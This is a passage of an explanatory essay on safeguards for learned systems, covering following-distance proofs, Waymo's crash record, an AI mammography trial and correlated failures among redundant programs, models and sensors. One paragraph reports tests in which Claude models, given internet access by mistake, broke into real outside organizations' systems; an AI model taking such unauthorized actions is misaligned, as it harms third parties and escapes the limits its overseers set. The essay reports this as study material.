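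An interlock could address the largest risk in the train-door example, the operator's override. Suppose the override could switch off the vision system but not the pressure sensor. The door could then trap a passenger only if the sensor failed too. With the same invented figures, the risk becomes

(1/100 + 1/10,000) × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 0.1 in 10,000. It was 1.1 before, and neither a second sensor nor a perfect model brought it below 1. Wheelchair users whom the model never detects gain much less. Their risk falls only from 11 to 10 in 10,000, because the pressure sensor was already their only automatic protection.

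The drawback is that when the pressure sensor reports a passenger who isn't there, the operator can no longer release the train remotely, and somebody has to walk to the door. The reverse-thrust interlock at Warsaw had the same drawback.

### A following distance with a proof

On an open road, the barrier has to be a rule about how the car drives. The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They estimated that proving their target standard that way would take 30 billion miles, and the count would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

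RSS does not promise that a car will never be in an accident. A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbour swerves into it. The promise is that the car will not cause one, provided that other road users stay within stated limits. The simplest of its rules is not to hit anyone from behind. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

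or zero if that comes out negative. The symbols are:

- v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that delay.
- b is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- B is the hardest the front car will brake.

The formula describes the worst case within those limits. The front car brakes as hard as the assumptions allow, while the rear car speeds up for the whole response time and then brakes only as hard as it must. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted.

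Take both cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², rear braking of at least 5 m/s² and front braking of at most 8 m/s². The gap is then

10 + 0.375 + 46.225 − 25 = 31.6 metres.

Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A proof by induction shows that this rule prevents collisions. The rear car sets off with a safe gap, and if the gap later becomes unsafe, the required braking ends that episode without a collision. The next episode then begins from a safe gap too, so the same argument applies for as long as the car drives. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this for motion along the lane using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving machines.

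The proof holds only if the front car never brakes harder than B, which the rear car cannot verify. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap is 36.6 metres, and a rear car that keeps the 31.6 metres the rule requires could hit it at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

A more cautious value of B requires a longer gap between cars. The table shows the gap for three values of B and the number of cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly that gap.

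| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 31.6 m | 1,990 |
| 10 m/s² | 36.6 m | 1,750 |
| No limit | 56.6 m | 1,180 |

The last row is based on treating every car ahead as if it could stop instantly, a rule that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to choose the values, because setting B means deciding what drivers may assume about each other.

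The formula also assumes the front car's distance and speed are known. In most driverless cars a learned component helps to supply them, and if it misses the front car, the rule can't be applied. RSS therefore keeps the driving decision outside the learned component but still relies on that component for perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond by requiring at least two independent sensing systems to cover each object. They calculate that validation would then need about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. That reduction depends on the systems failing independently.

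### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general, including ones far more capable than a driverless car. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least an upper limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. In the following-distance example, the world model is the equations of motion with the limits on braking, the specification is that the rear car never hits the front one, and the verifier is KeYmaera X.

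Proponents of keeping safety outside the learned component argue mainly that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day. Proponents also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

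Each part of the programme is graded by how much assurance it would give. The options for a world model range from having none, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have audited or derived from physics. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. The highest grade of specification is a complete statement of everything people might want in every context, which nobody is close to writing. Some useful specifications are much more modest, such as a requirement that a DNA synthesizer be provably unable to make certain pathogens.

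Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that look for signs that the world model is wrong, along with a trustworthy backup system, since switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous. With these additions, their design closely resembles Simplex.

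### Can anyone model people and open streets?

Critics object that the world is too complicated for the world model to be accurate enough. People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate, and remark that such a model would amount to a general artificial intelligence.

One proposal is for the world model to specify a set of things a person might do, rather than predict what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every action in the set. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does this with the front car, which it assumes may brake at any rate up to a limit B. The approach is sound, but the set is hard to choose. If it is too small, someone will eventually do something outside it, and if it is too large, the car can hardly drive.

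Another reply is that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true of such systems, but it doesn't much help an engineer predict what a railway operator will do after a week of false alarms.

Dalrymple and colleagues' best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model those assumptions are at least written down where others can dispute them. This is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions, but they can still be false.

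They give a formula for the effect of an imperfect model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so if ε is one in a million, the proof guarantees a safe hour with a probability of only about 96.5 percent. The real figure may be much better, since an error in the model does not always lead to harm. But to guarantee a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, ε would have to be about 3 in 100 trillion, and the evidence for that number would have to come from outside the proof.

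He and colleagues would prove that the residual risk of a machine in complicated surroundings is below an agreed threshold, rather than prove that it is safe in every possible situation. They think the stricter proof is the wrong goal because the calculations are too large and the results are too cautious to be useful. They define residual risk as the total probability of the scenarios in which the system fails. This definition allows some failures if they are rare enough, and engineers can estimate the risk by statistical sampling.

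The weights now have to be right. He and colleagues would model surrounding drivers from recordings of ordinary traffic, assuming that the machine does not affect how those drivers behave. For people who interact with the machine directly, they would assume the worst behaviour that is reasonable to expect given the law and expert knowledge. Both are the kind of assumption about the environment that Jackson wanted engineers to write down.

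The effect on the total can be put in one line:

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm while the assumptions hold + chance that an assumption fails.

A proof can make the first part extremely small. Suppose it is one in a billion per hour, but a car ahead brakes harder than the model allows once in a million hours. The guarantee for the whole system is then about one in a million per hour, and a better proof would hardly change it.

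Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, accept that open environments leave a "residual assurance gap". They therefore separate what a learned controller can do from what it is authorised to do. The controller proposes actions and keeps its authority only while a monitor finds that the assumptions behind the safety argument still hold. When those assumptions fail, a simple verified controller takes over, as in the Simplex architecture.

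This helps with assumptions that a machine can observe, such as the weather or the age of a sensor reading. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions depend on hidden facts or future events, and that a threshold set by testing is not a guarantee. How hard the front car can brake is one such hidden fact, because no sensor can measure it until the car brakes.

Other assumptions seem too basic to think of checking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which the company's Claude models were supposed to have no internet access but had it because of a misconfiguration. In each case, a model gained unauthorized access to a real outside organization's systems.

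### What it costs

The loss of function is clearest on the road, where raising the assumed braking rate from 8 to 10 m/s² lowers a lane's capacity by about 12 percent. Engineers use the term "availability cost" for the useful operation lost to needless interventions. The rover's designers reduced this loss by narrowing the side margins, which also reduced the protection. Simplex restricts operation even when nothing goes wrong, because the complex controller must stay within the conditions from which the simple one can recover. For example, it would not let a new controller fly an aircraft at an angle from which the old one could not recover, even if the new one could fly safely at that angle.

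None of these sources gives the price of a complete system, but they do show what adds to the cost. A fence has to run the whole length of the track. Many designs put the safety functions on a separate computer, which adds weight and uses more power. Nesti and colleagues avoided the second computer by dividing one into two isolated halves, but they needed specialist software and skills, and on their rover, the safe half took up two processor cores. They also had to divide the sensors and ports between the halves, which made the system harder to test.

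Proofs have been expensive because they take highly specialized labour. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of this work, and they argue that later systems could reuse the same specifications and tools, whereas thorough testing must be repeated for each new model. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, in which a model proposes a program or proof and an independent checker accepts or rejects it. Automation should make proofs cheaper, but it will not establish the physical facts they assume, such as how hard the car in front can brake.

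For some tasks, the main obstacle is the lack of a simple description of harm to build a barrier from, rather than money. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a medical system whose specification calls for precise diagnosis and effective treatment recommendations, which just restates the task. A pump can limit a dose without a model of the patient, but nobody knows how to build a simple device that recognizes a missed cancer.

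## The case for better models judged by their record

The third group of engineers would put most of the effort into the model. They would train it until it makes fewer harmful mistakes than the people or the older machine it replaces, then deploy it and count the injuries. Few of them would remove every safeguard. The main difference from the other two groups is that they accept as proof a better outcome than there would have been without the system.

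A fault tree leaves that comparison out. The one for the train door lists the ways the new system could trap a passenger, but it has no branch for the passengers a tired human guard would have trapped. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state road-safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. In *AI Reads First*, the physician Robin Blackstone (2026) makes a similar complaint about radiologists who want AI to do their paperwork but not to read mammograms, arguing that cancers were missed in the reading rather than the paperwork.

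### Why a better model might beat another safeguard

Safeguards are sometimes wrong too. At Warsaw, hand-written conditions kept reverse thrust locked on an aircraft that was already on the runway. Making a checker stricter usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, whereas a more accurate model can reduce both.

Waymo compares its cars with automatic emergency braking, a safeguard that stops a car when it is about to hit something. Emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes, so it prevents about one crash in eight. Waymo estimates that its own cars reduce injury crashes by about 80 percent across all types, including collisions at junctions, where emergency braking does little so far.

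Supporters also expect a learned system to improve with use. When a car makes a mistake, engineers can add similar scenes to the training data, retrain the model, test it and send the new version to every car. Human drivers mostly learn from their own mistakes. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it regularly encounters situations that a single driver would rarely see, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car.

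### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts the crashes that federal rules require it to report, regardless of who was at fault. To compare its record with that of human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported to police.

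The table converts Waymo's published rates into approximate crash counts. The confidence intervals are calculated from those counts and account for chance variation in them, but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
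| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, although there are still too few miles to compare deaths separately.

An outside check gives similar results. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Companies must report even trivial scrapes, which human drivers seldom report. The researchers therefore read every incident description and kept the 64 Waymo crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 0.32 times the human rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with a known injury, it was 0.19 times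 the human rate (0.11 to 0.32).

These figures are why supporters object to waiting for a nearly perfect model. Suppose driverless cars could replace 100 million miles of human driving a year, and the average rates applied. Waiting one year would then result in about 310 more injury crashes. If the delay produced a model with half as many injury crashes as today's, it would prevent about 34 more a year and need nine years to offset those extra crashes. Even this calculation favours waiting, because it ignores that developers could release today's model now and update it later. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled the same choice and found that deploying earlier prevented more harm.

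The record is strong evidence for Waymo's service as a whole, but it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the model. Remote staff also answer queries from the cars, and Waymo says this help is part of why it has been able to expand safely. An engineer who favours layered safeguards could therefore cite the same 82 percent as evidence for them.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

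Crash statistics compare cars and drivers that went to different places at different times. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who gets the new system. In MASAI, a trial of AI in breast screening, Swedish researchers randomised 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

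In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram as a layered safeguard, since the second may catch what the first misses. For the 53,043 women in the AI group, a trained model scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others.

In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. AI reduced their reading workload by 44 percent, and false positives did not rise significantly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse on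 this measure, and it did.

The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, which ecancer, a cancer news service, presented as an effect of AI. But an expert panel notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the difference was not statistically significant. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, did rise significantly, by 6.7 percentage points. But sensitivity also rises if screening finds more cancers that would never have harmed anyone. The panel thinks most of the extra cancers were worth finding, because they were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. A clear fall in interval cancers would be stronger evidence of a benefit.

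The MASAI trial suggests that removing a layer does not always make a system less safe. Most mammograms in the AI group had one human reader instead of two, and the results were at least as good as in the control group. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not support letting the model work alone.

### Whether the models keep improving

The evidence that the systems are steadily improving is weaker than the evidence that they already do well. An earlier version of Waymo's data page, covering the period to December 2025, also showed 82 percent fewer injury crashes. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones leaves about 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, again with a reduction of roughly 82 percent.

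*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving injury or damage fell from about 9.4 per million driverless miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, across all US operators. Some of that fall may be real, but the totals can't show how much, because in June 2025 the government stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes. Waymo (2025) dropped its own comparison on that measure because the figures from before and after the change were no longer comparable.

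Teoh and colleagues take a more favourable view. They think Waymo has stayed as safe as it was while expanding into new places, which might not have been possible with an unchanged model.

Breast screening allows a cleaner test, because researchers can run two versions of a model on the same images. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figure went from 45.0 to 44.5 percent. The update therefore improved the model's detection of cancers that radiologists were already catching, but not of those they had missed. Some interval cancers are invisible at the time of screening, so no model could reach 100 percent, but a developer who counted only the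 cancers found at screening would report solid progress.

### What an average can hide

An average can hide large differences, as in the train-door example, where a model that missed 1 person in 100 could miss every wheelchair user. Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. It had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. In most serious rear-end crashes involving automated cars, the other vehicle hit the automated car.

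More miles can resolve this concern for large groups of road users. Teoh and colleagues found no advantage for cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with them was 1.19 times the human rate, but this estimate was based on three crashes and had a confidence interval of 0.38 to 3.69. With over five times the mileage, Waymo now reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

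More miles help much less with a small group that the crash forms do not identify. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against 93 expected. Suppose one of those 93 would have involved a wheelchair user. If Waymo's cars were five times as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are, about five of the seven crashes could have involved wheelchair users, and the published reduction would still be 93 percent. Nothing suggests this is happening, but the total cannot rule it out. An engineer who suspects such a failure has to test for it directly.

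### Which roads and which drivers

The comparison is only reliable if the data for human drivers and for Waymo are closely matched. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the reduction is 76 percent based on Teoh and colleagues' figures. The human crash rates behind those percentages differ much more, with Waymo using 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues using 1.27.

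Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest presumably comes from geography, since Waymo gives extra weight to the busy streets where its taxis work, while Teoh and colleagues cover the whole urban area. Waymo's weighting is probably fairer for its own routes. But the estimated benefit depends on the adjustment, and neither comparison covers freeways. Analysts also caution that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

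Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares driverless cars from several companies with human-driven ones in crashes above a set level of severity. Somebody was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44 percent. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent gap.

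Empty cars make Waymo's crashes look milder than they would otherwise be, but they can't explain why there are so few. As Waymo points out, its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag are down by 82 percent too.

The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding, and a headline in Streetsblog USA (2026) called that bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo answers that its cars replace the average driver, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A study with the insurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving recent models with modern safety features, which is a somewhat harder test. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational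 Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than the drivers of those newer cars.

### Who supplies the numbers

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Most of its competitors publish little or none, and no national rule requires them to. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable driverless crashes by Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. They could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage. Judging systems by their record currently works for the one large operator that chose to publish enough data, and its results are weak evidence about the others.

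Operators also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle had hit the other, based only on the points of contact in these descriptions. In 26 crashes, separate data on the form indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The model's classification matched in only 7 of them, which Jang attributes partly to the operators' wording. This is a bigger problem for Teoh and colleagues, who relied on the descriptions, than for Waymo's injury and airbag counts, which come mainly from the coded parts of the form.

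Trent Victor, a safety researcher at Waymo, told NBC Bay Area in 2024 that calls for more miles were a way of "putting doubt into people's minds". He wanted scientifically sound evidence and partners to help confirm it. Since September 2024, Waymo has let anyone download its mileage and a list of its crashes, which outsiders can match to the federal reports. Swiss Re's insurance claims provide another check because they don't depend on how Waymo describes a crash.

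Even a fully audited record covers only software that has already been on the road. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. It decides whether a new release is safe enough by testing it against acceptance criteria set beforehand and relying on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. It uses the combined crash figures only later, to check whether those decisions were right.

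## Do safeguards fail independently?

A new release of a driving system has no crash record of its own, so engineers often estimate its risk by multiplying the failure rates of its safeguards. This can make two mediocre safeguards look excellent in combination. The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that when one safeguard fails, the other is no more likely to fail than usual.

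### What the multiplication assumes

For any two safeguards A and B, the chance that both fail is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

The probability that safeguards A and B both fail is A's failure rate multiplied by B's failure rate when A has failed. The usual calculation uses B's average failure rate instead, but the cases where A fails may be far from typical. If a camera misses pedestrians mainly in fog, the relevant figure for the backup sensor is its failure rate in fog.

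Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail at once for a shared reason. One aircraft crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system that had been tripled for safety. The two spoiler signals at Warsaw were another example.

For two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂, the effect of dependence fits in one formula:

joint failure = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

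Here r is the correlation between the two checkers' errors. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both checkers fail on exactly the same inputs. The formula comes from rearranging the definition of correlation, which is the amount by which the joint failure rate exceeds p₁p₂, divided by the product of the two errors' standard deviations. The table applies the formula to two checkers that are each wrong 1 percent of the time.

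| Correlation r | Both fail, per 10,000 inputs | Factor by which the second checker cuts failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |

If two checkers each fail 1% of the time, even a correlation of 0.01 between their failures roughly doubles how often both fail, compared with independent failures. When both checkers have error rate p and their failures have correlation r, the chance that the second fails after the first has failed is p + r(1 − p), which is never less than r. At a correlation of 0.3, a second checker therefore cannot cut failures by more than a factor of about three, however accurate both become.

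Dependence can also change which part of a system contributes most of the risk. In the train-door example, a correlation of 0.1 between the camera and the pressure sensor would raise their joint failures from 0.1 to 3.2 in 10,000, which is more than the operator's override contributes.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence concerns N-version programming, a technique for ordinary software. Separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Advocates expected the teams to make unrelated mistakes. Some argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and someone even suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

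Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities each to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million cases. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

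The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 127 tests with multiple failures. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher (z = 100.51).

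Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the results. The coincident failures involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain them.

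Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and some of his former students blamed a casual development process for Knight and Leveson's result. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group had since tested 20 programs developed by a method close to the one Avizienis recommended, and had also rejected independence. They added that they had never advised against using the technique, and had concluded only that reliability estimates based on independence may be too optimistic.

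### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a theoretical explanation in 1985. They supposed that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team writes a program that fails on input x. The average failure rate of one program is then the average of θ over all inputs. Two teams that never communicate will both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so their joint failure rate is the average of θ², which equals

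(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

When teams independently write programs for the same task, the probability that two programs fail on the same input is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so programs fail together more often than multiplication predicts. Suppose every program handles 99 percent of inputs correctly, but half of all programs fail on each of the remaining inputs. One program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs on average, and two fail together on 0.25 percent, which is 100 times what multiplication predicts. Keeping the teams apart cannot fix this, because the dependence comes from some inputs being harder than others.

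Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later pointed out that different inputs may be hard for different methods. A covariance between the two methods' difficulty functions then replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* describes an example in a pair of reactor-protection programs. One program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so they never failed together. A designer who wants this effect has to choose methods with different weaknesses, because a second team using the same method is unlikely to produce it.

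Bishop also gives a reason not to apply the 1986 numbers directly to other programs. The launch task combines many conditions with "or". If one condition is true, the combined answer is true even when a program gets another condition wrong, which hides the error. Errors in different programs so show up on the same inputs, when the other conditions are false. Bishop thinks the task may be close to a worst case for this effect.

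### The same task with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They made 69 attempts, using five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to a million more.

More than half of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the failing programs mishandled the same two launch conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, but the smallest circle containing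 them is only as wide as the distance between the two end points.

Writing programs in different languages did little to prevent them from failing on the same tests. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where each program had failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

They then took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence that the method is useful. But independent failures would have brought the mean below one. Most of the improvement comes from outvoting a single bad program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs failed 173 times on average. Voting is good at overruling one bad program when nobody knows in advance which one it is,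 but it does much less about a mistake that many programs share. The worst group of three still failed 419 times.

A broader study of generated code also found that failures were not independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve models on 224 contest-style problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved a little over 40 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30 percent when one model wrote all the versions. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages or prompts.

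### Models that check each other

Learned components that perform the same task may also share training data, which can make their errors more correlated. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?*, trained pairs of small neural networks to recognize handwritten letters. When both networks learned from the same pictures, the correlation between their errors was 0.71. Training them on separate pictures lowered it to 0.58, while changing the network's design or its random starting values made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.58, two networks that are each wrong on about 10 percent of letters are both wrong on about 6.5 percent, compared with 1.1 percent if their errors were independent. Penalizing shared errors during training removed the correlation but made the individual networks less accurate.

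The designs in that experiment differed by only one layer. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) compared less similar methods. On one set of pictures, the errors of convolutional networks, a standard design for images, were only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of classifier, though similar methods had strongly correlated errors. Correlations were more widespread among language models, which Li and colleagues attribute to their similar underlying design. They used small samples and did not try to get the best accuracy from each model, so the results are better evidence about which methods resemble each other than about finished products.

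More accurate language models seem to share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

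Unlike r in the formula, this measure covers only cases in which both models are wrong, and it shows how often they are wrong in the same way. It still matters to a developer who uses one model to screen another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Some of the agreement among accurate models may be harmless, because two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error if the answer key is wrong.

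A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different model family. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (November 2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana measured how much this helps, using 15 models from five families. Each model judged the same true and false claims, and a simple classifier read its verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the verdicts, cross-family pairing again lowered the correlation, but the share of joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

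These models were wrong about a fifth of the time, so even independent errors would often have coincided. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, so lowering it could have only a limited effect. By the formula, if two checkers are each wrong 1 percent of the time, nearly all their joint errors come from correlation, and the same drop from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut them by about 27 percent. Using a different model family may therefore help accurate checkers more than these results suggest, if the correlation falls as much for them. They would still make about 27 joint errors per 10,000 cases, compared with 1 if their errors were independent.

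### Cameras, lidar and radar

Sensors that work by different physical principles should come closest to failing independently, since conditions that are hard for one may be easy for another. Low sun can blind a camera while radar keeps measuring distances. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues for keeping the sensing channels separate to make use of this difference. If software merges all the sensors into one picture of the road, they overlap but are not independent. A car with a separate channel that uses only radar and lidar could continue safely when mud covers a camera.

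Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. The table converts their results into miss rates and correlations, which can be used to test whether the two detectors fail independently.

| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both would miss if independent | Both miss | Correlation r |
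|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

These rates cover every labelled object in individual scenes, including distant and partly hidden ones, and an object counts as missed if the detector placed it too far from its true position. A moving car usually has many more chances to detect each object, so the rates are not collision risks.

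Combining sensors that work on different physical principles helps at close range, where the correlation between their failures is 0.16, far below the 0.58 for letter-reading networks with separate training data. At that range, adding lidar to the camera cuts misses from 18.7 to 5.2 percent. Both sensors perform worse farther away, because a distant object covers fewer pixels and reflects fewer laser pulses. Distance thus makes an input harder for both sensors, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account of shared difficulty, and this partly explains why the correlation is higher over all distances than close to the car.

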